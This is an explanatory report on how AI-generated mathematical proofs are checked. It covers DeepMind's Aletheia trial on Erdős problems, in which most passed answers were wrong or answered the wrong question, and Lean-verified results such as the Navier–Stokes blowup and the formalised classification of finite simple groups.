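Ordinary improvements to a model can also make its errors harder to see. Feng and colleagues found that training Aletheia to search the web greatly reduced citations of papers that don't exist, but the remaining errors were subtler. In one proof, the model attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it.

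A proof's appearance affects how some models grade it. In *QEDBENCH*, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak (about 0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

Another approach is to train models to write proofs that are easy to check. In a prover–verifier game, developers train one model to write answers that a weaker model can verify. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs in their own format, which divides a proof into short, self-contained parts, but they have not yet done this. They also cite evidence that selecting among candidate proofs helps somewhat even without such training. When a system generates more candidates, it checks its own work more accurately, partly because a larger pool contains more proofs that the checker can follow.

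Legibility is still a proxy measure. Training against a weak verifier should remove the errors the verifier can detect, but there is no direct reason to expect it to reduce the errors the verifier misses. The training would be most useful if it also made those missed errors easier for an expert to find.

### Evidence on remedies

Splitting a proof into short parts is the checking method with the best support. In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The model flagged the error once it had the later step and the exact earlier statement side by side. On the First Proof test, splitting raised the share of errors GPT-5.5 found from 54% to 66%, without increasing the proportion of false objections.

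*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared a step-by-step checker with graders that read the whole proof, using 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. The whole-proof graders repeatedly passed some of the invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. The step-by-step checker found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the 11 valid ones. With only 10 invalid proofs, its true detection rate could be as low as about 74%.

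When a proof is split into parts for checking, the model that rewrites it may change its meaning, and a checker that sees only one part may object because it lacks context. Nie and colleagues therefore give the checker the whole proof and ask about one alleged error at a time. Compared with asking the same model whether the whole proof was valid, this raised the chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a good one from 68% to 90%.

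Repeating the same check helps surprisingly little. Repeated runs on the split First Proof solutions raised the share of errors GPT-5.5 found from 66% to 71%, or about one more error out of 24. If the runs had missed errors independently, just two runs would have found 88%. Ospanov and colleagues found that a vote over 16 attempts improved agreement with experts by about 5% over a single attempt.

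Using different models should help more, because their errors are less correlated, but the research-level evidence is indirect. The system described in *ProofCouncil* (2026), which combined models from three companies, did better than GPT-5.5 Pro alone on First Proof's June batch. But it spent far more per problem, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better checking and how much from more attempts at a proof.

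There is much less evidence on whether it helps to ask a model to mark the steps it is unsure of. *Theorist Toolbox* argues that a model's confidence is uninformative about whether it is correct. If so, an unmarked step needs as much scrutiny as a marked one. First Proof's October rules at least removed the penalty for admitting that a result was partial. According to *From Solvers to Research*, an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness instead of a negative mark. Readers may do better to ignore the model's markings and start with the places where a proof appeals to "standard arguments" or to a cited theorem.

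Letting a system leave problems unanswered reduces the number of wrong proofs. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. At those rates, 100 exercises would produce fewer than 11 wrong proofs. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in exchange for higher accuracy.

Aletheia uses its own checker to decide whether to answer, so its decisions to withhold an answer are only as reliable as the checker. On open Erdős problems, where correct proofs are much rarer, most of the gradable answers that the checker passed were wrong.

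## A systematic trial on open Erdős problems

Developers seldom publish their failures, but Google DeepMind published those from the trial that produced these wrong answers. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng and colleagues report how many answers passed each stage of checking, including how many were correct but useless.

### What "open" means on the Erdős website

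Erdős scattered his problems over more than 1,000 papers and sometimes worded them unclearly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 for his own use. Where the wording was ambiguous, he chose the version that made the most sense. When DeepMind's team wrote its report, his site listed 1,179 problems, with 483 marked as solved.

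Calling an Erdős problem "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. The label doesn't require that anyone has tried to solve the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems labeled "open". An AI system can therefore move a problem from "open" to "solved" without doing any new mathematics.

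### From 700 problems to four new results

Aletheia attempted the problems between 2 and 9 December. Its own model grader, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 of the answers. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates, accepting that some of their judgements would be rough. A smaller group of specialists then reviewed the candidates and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

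Twelve of the 212 answers got no definite verdict, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. In five of those 13, Aletheia found a solution in the literature. In another four, it worked out a solution that somebody else already had. The remaining four seemed to be new, though two of them settled only part of a problem.

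The success rate depends on what one divides by.

| Ratio | Rate | The question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63 of 200 | 31.5% | If the model grader passes an answer, how likely is the proof to be correct? |
| 13 of 200 | 6.5% | If the model grader passes an answer, how likely is it to be correct and to address the intended question? |
| 13 of 63 | 20.6% | If a perfect checker removed every flawed proof, how many of the rest would address the intended question? |
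| 13 of 700 | 1.9% | How often does an attempt on a listed problem end in a useful answer, old or new? |
| 8 of 700 | 1.1% | How often does the model work out a correct answer instead of finding one in print? |
| 4 of 700 | 0.6% | How often does an attempt produce something apparently new? |

The rates out of 700 are the right ones for a laboratory estimating what another run would yield. A mathematician asked to read the output needs the rates out of 200, and can expect to read about 50 answers for each new result. *From Solvers to Research* warns against calling 13 out of 700 a proof-success rate, because the 13 include literature searches and nobody confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

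For automatic checking, the most important result is that only 13 of the 63 correct solutions were useful. Even a flawless proof checker would have accepted the other 50.

### Fifty correct but empty solutions

Most of the empty solutions came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains how it uses these terms, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations, and the model often used a different legitimate meaning. Feng and colleagues report, for example, confusion between two operations called convolution, which number theorists often write with the same star symbol.

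Problem 66 shows how such a mix-up can make a question trivial. For a set A of positive integers, let r(n) be the number of ways to write n as a + b with both numbers in A. The problem asks whether r(n)/log n can converge to a nonzero limit for some A. The function r is the additive convolution 1_A ∗ 1_A, where 1_A equals 1 on members of A and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose a system takes the star to mean Dirichlet convolution, which counts the ways to write n as a × b. A prime p can only be written as 1 × p or p × 1, so its count is at most 2. Since log p grows without bound, the ratio tends to zero along the primes, and no set A can give it a nonzero limit. The system would have a complete three-line proof that the answer is "no", but the proof wouldn't resolve the original problem, which is about sums. That problem was still open in August 2026, when Bloom put it among the most interesting ones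 left on his site.

Including the site's definitions in the prompt would probably have prevented many of these misreadings. It would not have replaced all 50 empty solutions with real ones, because the intended problems are usually harder.

### Problem 75 and a misprint by Erdős

Erdős himself had misstated problem 75, so better definitions would not have helped. Another DeepMind model solved the stronger version, which asks for an infinite graph that needs ℵ₁ colours if linked points must have different colours. In every finite piece of the graph, at least a fixed fraction of the points must still have no links among them. Erdős had left out the condition that the whole graph have only ℵ₁ points.

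The model used a shift graph. Its points are pairs (x, y), with x before y in some long ordering, and a link joins (x, y) to (y, z). To find unlinked points among any n points, we can randomly assign each coordinate to group A or B and keep the pairs with x in A and y in B. No two kept pairs are linked, because the coordinate they share would have to be in both groups. Each pair is kept with probability ¼, so some assignment keeps at least n/4 of them.

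This part of the argument is correct and rather elegant. But the construction needs an ordering so long that the graph has more than ℵ₁ points, which only the misprinted version allows. (Another step was invalid as written, and the team repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.)

Erdős had worded the problem correctly elsewhere, including in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. That paper also contains essentially the same proof of the misprinted version as the model's. The model did not cite the paper, and the team couldn't tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or reproduced it.

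### Problem 1051, on which five mathematicians disagreed

Problem 1051 concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers a₁, a₂, … that grow at least doubly exponentially, roughly like c^(2ⁿ) for some c above 1. The question is whether the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) over all n must be irrational, and Aletheia proved that it must.

The published proof assumes that the sum is a fraction p/q. Multiplying the part of the sum from the nth term onwards by q and by a₁a₂…aₙ then gives a positive whole number, so that part of the sum is at least 1/(q·a₁a₂…aₙ). This bound contradicts the growth of the sequence.

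Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer. One marked it incorrect because it justified an important deduction too loosely, with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". The other four accepted it because they thought the step was standard enough to leave out. They still disagreed after debating it, so the team published the output of another run instead.

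The team valued this result most. If the dissenting mathematician had been its only reader, the proof would have been recorded as flawed. A formal proof can settle such a dispute, and Kevin Barreto, one of the team, later wrote one in Lean. Steps that experts accept without a detailed argument can take up most of the work when a machine formalises a proof. When the *LeanMarathon* harness formalised the paper that generalises the result, eight of its 16 repairs concerned one such step, a bound on the tail of the series.

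### Why the literature search took longest

A reader checking a proof can stop at a fatal error or at the end of the text, but a search for earlier work has no natural end. Not finding a paper is weak evidence that none exists, especially since the earlier solution may use different terms or appear in a paper on another subject.

Problem 397 shows how far a search may have to reach. Write c(n) for the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of such numbers, with all the n different, can equal one another. Aletheia found a formula that produces infinitely many. Its smallest case is

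c(3) × c(4) × c(50) = c(2) × c(6) × c(49).

The team later learned that the question was nearly identical to one on China's 2012 olympiad selection test. A commenter on the web forum where the test question appears calls it "too easy". Few people would search a competition training forum to find out whether a research problem was open.

When the team released its paper, the number of results counted as new had already fallen from nine to five because of earlier literature. It fell to four in February 2026 because of problem 935, about repeated prime factors in products of consecutive integers. Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, in a comment on problem 367. Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was newer than the model's training data, so the model had found the argument independently,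 two weeks after van Doorn posted it.

Aletheia probably drew its solution to Problem 1089 from its training data. It never opened the 1981 paper that contains the solution, but its reasoning repeatedly mentions that paper's sequel. The team considers this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism". Logs record what a model looked up during a run but not what it absorbed in training, so they cannot rule out this kind of plagiarism.

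In the team's experience, human mathematicians rarely duplicate published work like this. AI systems do it often partly because the problems they can solve are more likely to have been solved already. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 "open" problems have forgotten solutions, and that these are the easier ones. If a system solves 5% of them and 0.5% of the other 900, it will solve about five old problems and four or five new ones. Just over half of its successes will be rediscoveries, even though 90% of the problems were open. Feng and colleagues suspect that people had already found even the solutions still counted as new, but had thought them too minor to publish.

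Checking every result before announcing any also has a drawback, because others may announce first. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI solution to problem 333 on Bloom's site, describing it as possibly the first by a language model working alone. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had solved the problem in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had identified that earlier solution in its December run, but DeepMind was still checking the other results and had not yet announced any.

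### What the four results were worth

The team thinks the problems it resolved were still "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. It considers some of its solutions student exercises given the existing literature, and thinks the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems except perhaps 1051. It calls even 1051 only slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest.

The team published its failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, who started the public register of AI work on the Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues use the figures to examine the common claim that AI is accelerating science. People who make this claim usually cite cases in which AI finished a task faster than a person would have. Calculating the net effect would require subtracting the hours people spent rejecting wrong proofs, tracing subtle errors and searching for uncredited sources.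 In this trial, experts did some of this work on 212 answers to obtain four minor results. The team is still optimistic that the balance will improve.

### Limits of the trial

The 1.9% figure is a minimum, because nobody examined the 488 answers that the model grader did not pass. If 2% of those were correct on the intended reading, they would add about ten useful answers to the 13.

The hurried first round probably also lowered the count, because a specialist could still catch a bad proof that a non-specialist had accepted, but a good proof that a non-specialist rejected was probably lost. A system with the site's definitions would have wasted fewer attempts. All three limits suggest that Aletheia could have produced more useful answers than the trial found. The number of new results, however, is a maximum, since someone may still find earlier solutions to the remaining four.

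### AI results on the Erdős list in 2026

The results on Erdős problems in early 2026 were much like Aletheia's. In January, Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. Tao described it as solved more or less autonomously, although people had already proved similar results by similar methods. Soon afterwards the same model solved problem 281, which Tao called perhaps the most unambiguous case so far of AI solving an open problem. Somebody then found an older solution that used a different argument.

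The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that puts their success rate at 1% to 2%. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by finding old papers.

In May another DeepMind team ran an agent on the 353 statements from the Erdős list that had been formalized in Lean by then, and reported nine successes. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine covered seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. On one of the others, the agent had disproved the conjecture under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, but the problem remained open under a third.

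On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a much more significant result. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, "without any hesitation".

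In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Three were Erdős problems. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 per solution but didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

*FrontierMath Erdős* partly addressed the failure to report how many problems were attempted, since Bloom fixed its list before any model tried it. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures within the standard budget and five with larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. One of the five was problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem is to find how small N can be if the numbers from 1 to N include n whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of two achieve this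 with N = 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the model disproved this.

OpenAI's largest release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who questions how much help the model had and regards the single-prompt account as unverified until outsiders can replicate it.

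### Has the share of valuable results risen?

Four runs have a known denominator.

| Run | Attempted | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 listed problems | 4 apparently new results | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's Lean agent, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 statements resolved | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as important | 2 within budget | 2.9% |
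| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems from many fields | 372 groups of results | About 9% |

These figures don't form a clear trend, because the problems, budgets and definitions of success all changed. But Bloom's 68 conjectures are much harder than the average problem on his site, so solving 2.9% of them is a far greater achievement than solving 0.6% of Aletheia's list. The easiest problems also tend to be solved first, which should have lowered the later success rates.

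The Erdős problems that AI solves have become more important as well as more numerous. Bloom estimates that before August 2026 AI had solved only three to five problems of the calibre of his 68. By the end of June, the register of AI work listed at least 57 apparently new contributions made without significant human help, so fewer than one in ten was of that standard. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Few of the 17 would have been solved if AI systems were still solving only neglected problems. The count includes solutions by anyone, after an unknown number of attempts, so 17 out of 68 is not the success rate of any system.

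The current ratio of wrong or empty answers to good ones is less clear. OpenAI later withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs, whereas 137 of the 200 definite verdicts on Aletheia's answers were "fundamentally flawed". This comparison is biased toward the newer model, because OpenAI released finished work and DeepMind counted every answer its grader had passed.

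Other mathematicians are already using the best of the new results. People improved on the unit distance counterexample within weeks, and a group of four that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. The proofs from *FrontierMath Erdős* are at an earlier stage. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five, and for problem 1 he recast the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski regard these explanations as placeholders until experts write full papers. By contrast, Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

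## Case reports: what computer-checked proofs establish

A computer can check a proof that no human has read. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and mathematicians used Lean to check several very long proofs of famous statements. The checks leave almost no doubt that each theorem follows from its definitions. People still had to decide whether each formal theorem stated what they meant to prove, and to work out why it was true.

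### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which authors write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. A finished Lean proof is a record of every logical step. Authors seldom write this record by hand. Instead, they or an AI system give commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", which Lean expands into steps. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks the record against the rules of logic. Mistakes by the author or AI system can prevent a proof from being completed, but the kernel rejects any step that breaks those rules.

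A reader therefore needs to trust only the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, warns that even computer checks can go wrong. The kernel is unlikely to be the cause, because many people have examined it and separate programs can repeat its checks.

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem uses, which makes axioms easy to inspect. The project *odd-order* (2026) formalises the Feit–Thompson theorem, which says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and it is solvable if it can be built from commutative pieces. Lean lists only three axioms for this theorem, all standard, one of which allows one to choose an element from any non-empty collection.

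Authors can also add their own axioms. Floris van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, openly added one that proves any statement, so that he could state theorems and leave out their proofs. If someone added such an axiom covertly, it would still appear in Lean's list of axioms.

Definitions and statements take more judgement. The theorem in *odd-order* fits on two lines and uses only terms from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whose definitions many other proofs already rely on. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a large library of formal group theory, contrasts statements that are easy to vet with harder ones about groups of matrices.

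### How one wrong definition makes a theorem trivial

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as with 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered since antiquity whether an odd number can be perfect. Suppose an AI system announces that none can, and its Lean file contains these lines:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem no_odd_perfect (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) (hodd : Odd n) : ¬ IsPerfect n
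```

The definition of a perfect number adds up `n.divisors`, which includes n itself. It should have used `n.properDivisors`, which leaves n out. Every n above 1 has 1 and n as divisors, so the sum is at least n + 1 and can't equal n. The proof takes a few lines and the kernel accepts it, but the theorem it proves is not about perfect numbers.

Anyone who reads the definition carefully will find the mistake, but in a large project a definition may rest on hundreds of others. One quick check is to try to prove facts that should follow easily from the definition. Here, an attempt to prove that 6 is perfect would fail, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. People can also approve the statement before anyone attempts a proof, as on the public leaderboard run by Lean, where people review each new problem and a program verifies the solutions.

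### The easier version of Erdős problem 124

The definitions in Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 were correct, but the proof settles only the easier version of the problem, which Erdős published in 1997. The harder version, from 1996, differs by one exponent.

The problem concerns a few whole numbers d, called bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the chosen bases, using each power at most once. In the 1997 version, the powers start from d⁰, so every base supplies a 1. In the 1996 version, they start from d¹ or higher, and the bases have no common factor.

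The 1997 version has a short proof, which starts by listing all the powers in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. For any power x above 1 on the list, the formula for a geometric series shows that the powers of each base d that are below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1. Each new power is therefore at most one more than the total of everything before it, so no number is skipped. In the example, the three 1s reach every number up to 3, adding the 3 reaches every number up to 6, and adding the 4 reaches every number up to 10.

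The argument fails without the 1s. The powers of 3, 4 and 7, starting from the first power, can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6, and proving that such gaps eventually stop is much harder. Lean can't flag the difference because both versions are legitimate questions, so finding it took someone who knew the 1996 paper.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

Human and AI readers miss more errors as proofs get longer, but the kernel checks the last step as strictly as the first. A formal proof is therefore most useful for arguments that are too long to referee well.

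The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations can be resolved by proving any one of four statements, A to D. Under A and B, a fluid's motion stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, the motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports proofs of C and D. In the reported solution, a fluid starts at rest and its speed grows without bound in finite time, although the force on it stays smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

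Most of the difficulty lies in keeping the force smooth. The equations have the form N(u) = f, where u is the motion and f is the force. Anyone can pick a motion that blows up and define f as N(u), but then f usually blows up too. In OpenAI's proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches thin. The terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the leftover force stays smooth.

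Experts had to read the hypotheses closely, because a formal statement that did not require the force to be smooth at the moment of blowup would be almost as empty as the invented theorem about perfect numbers. It helped that the statement was already in *Formal Conjectures* and had not been written to fit a particular proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* asks whether a blowup under an applied force meets the Clay Institute's formulation. It does, because statement C explicitly includes a force, but the result leaves open what a fluid does without one.

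Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. Mathematicians were less impressed by the proof's ideas. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University was awed by the feat but said that the AI had followed mathematicians who had spent many years developing the approach. Those mathematicians were mainly Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Mohammed Abouzaid, the First Proof organiser, said that AI was still not making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics.

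### Blowup without a force, and a proof with no prose

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. On the same day, Alpöge released an internal AI model's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central statement about prime numbers. Lean checked all three proofs. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked them by how "digested" they were.

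The Euler proof came first because it was already readable. The Navier–Stokes paper was readable only in a technical sense, but its strategy was clear. The idea is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao thought the paper still needed a professional write-up.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was enormous and existed only as Lean code. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, which connects number theory with distant parts of mathematics. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, Alpöge said the code was obviously "full of garbage". The code soon shrank to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in the most compressed version, and Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof.

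"Verified in Lean" therefore described both a paper that a graduate student could study and code that nobody could yet explain. The same had happened in September, when Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for simpler equations with a force. Tao (2026) reports in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that they called their own draft "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They spent weeks rewriting it. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call, but Tao still needed more time with them afterwards.

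### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the pieces from which finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean, or about 2,900 lines per printed page, in 24 days.

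This case is valuable because it tests human proofs rather than AI ones. Axiom found many small slips, such as typographical errors and dropped hypotheses, and 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve. If all 34 were real errors, that is about one per 440 pages. At that rate, a 200-page proof would have roughly a 36% chance of containing at least one.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that nothing is missing from the list. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) explains that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof depended on a false assertion. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) gives a counterexample, a group of matrices called PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, to prove a new theorem that closes the gap, building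 on a theory Solomon published in 1976. The classification proof had needed repair before. Mathematicians announced it complete in 1983, but one gap remained until 2004, when a 1,221-page paper filled it.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, states that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. Readers still have to check the final list of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, some with intricate definitions.

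Some mistakes in such a list are more dangerous than others. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. But if the definition of a family included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

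*FormaTheoria* shows one way to guard against an overly generous list of groups. It states a related result, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, as an equivalence, so the proof must show both that every group with a certain property is on the list and that every group on the list has the property. The second part can't be proved if the list includes a group without the property.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

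Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations. OpenAI's internal model proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. In October it found methods that come arbitrarily close to this exponent. A 111-page paper dated 24 November, described in Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, proves that no lower exponent is possible by showing that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, that is at least 500 million operations to produce 100 million entries.

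The proof is by contradiction. It begins with a network that finds repeated items by sorting a list and comparing neighbours. If matrices could be multiplied with a smaller exponent, many such networks could share so much computation that their combined size would be below a known minimum.

*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the formal proof covers only methods that never divide, while the paper also allows division. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't help with calculations of this type over infinite number systems, so an expert can tell that the difference matters little. A reader who didn't know Strassen's result couldn't judge how much of the theorem Lean had checked.

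In *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Kasanmascheff reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof that the exponent is above 2 at all than by the value 9/4. The article also mentions the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun's claim that the exponent is 2. If the formal statement accurately expresses the result, Sun must be wrong, and readers can know this without following either argument.

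Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams read the paper and noticed an intermediate result that OpenAI had not announced. The result shows that in circuits that detect repeated items in a list, the number of logic gates must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind for general circuits since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result, and described the text as long and hard to follow. The Lean version doesn't fully cover this result, so specialists have to check it themselves.

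### When experts disagree about what a theorem means

It was fairly clear what a faithful statement would say in each of these cases. That is less clear for another Millennium problem, which asks for a rigorous construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the physics behind the nuclear forces. OpenAI gave a group of outside reviewers 1,147 pages on this and related theories, along with Lean code.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the reviewers mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the claims in prose. He rejects the suggestion that the work solves half of the prize problem. He also objects to OpenAI describing one part as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, since the construction has no Higgs field. Woit is a harsh critic and admits he took only a quick look at some of the text. But a formal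 check can't answer his objection about the Higgs field, because that objection concerns whether the mathematical object is the one physicists mean.

### Is a checked answer most of the value?

One view is that a correct answer to an important question is most of what people wanted. For example, many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, Gary Miller showed that if the generalized version is true, a simple, fast test can decide with certainty whether a number is prime. A Lean proof of the generalized version would make that result unconditional, and people could use it without understanding the proof.

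Mathematicians also used the classification of finite simple groups for decades, although Huxiu notes that no one person had read the whole proof. Checked results can also support further automated work. Mehta reports that Axiom has formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, as a foundation AI agents can build on.

William Thurston took the opposing view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), arguing that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because people also wanted a proof they could understand, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

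Thurston drew his best evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians found his papers hard to absorb, and within a few years many had left the field, even though he thought plenty of good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to explain his way of thinking, and that field grew.

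Tao makes much the same argument in 2026. He calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding, and thinks that without that understanding even the Navier–Stokes problem matters far less than popular accounts suggest. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reports that five days before OpenAI's announcement, he warned that a company might solve the problem in secret with enormous computing power and add almost nothing to mathematics. After the announcement, according to The Straits Times, he wrote that the goal had been reached at the cost of lessons, insights and collaborations. He and 24 other Fields medallists signed a letter warning of a possible "destructive effect" on mathematics.

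Defector describes how the damage might come about. Mathematicians find new conjectures, and learn which methods are promising, while struggling with old ones. If machines settle the old ones quickly, fewer people will struggle with them, and mathematicians may find fewer good questions.

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise. He argues that knowledge is of little use to people who can't understand it, so people who can explain what an AI system has done should become more valuable. He supports this with an experiment on readers of a German newspaper. After trying to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, they trusted the newspaper less but visited it more. The analogy is loose, because a newspaper vouches for facts, while a mathematician explains an argument that Lean has already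 checked.

The value of a bare answer seems to depend on the question. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true would be useful immediately because so many results depend on it. Few results depended on whether a carefully designed force can make an ideal fluid blow up, so most of the value of that proof has to come from the mechanism it reveals. People can still study a proof after Lean has checked it, as Zamir and Williams did. But Thurston's experience suggests that too few people may want to, particularly if the credit has already gone to whoever produced the checked answer.

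### STOC 2027 and the demand for explanation

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference has therefore introduced experimental rules. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

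These rules address a problem that a correctness check would miss. A paper can be right, new and important even if none of its authors can answer a question about it. Reviewers also have far more to read. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

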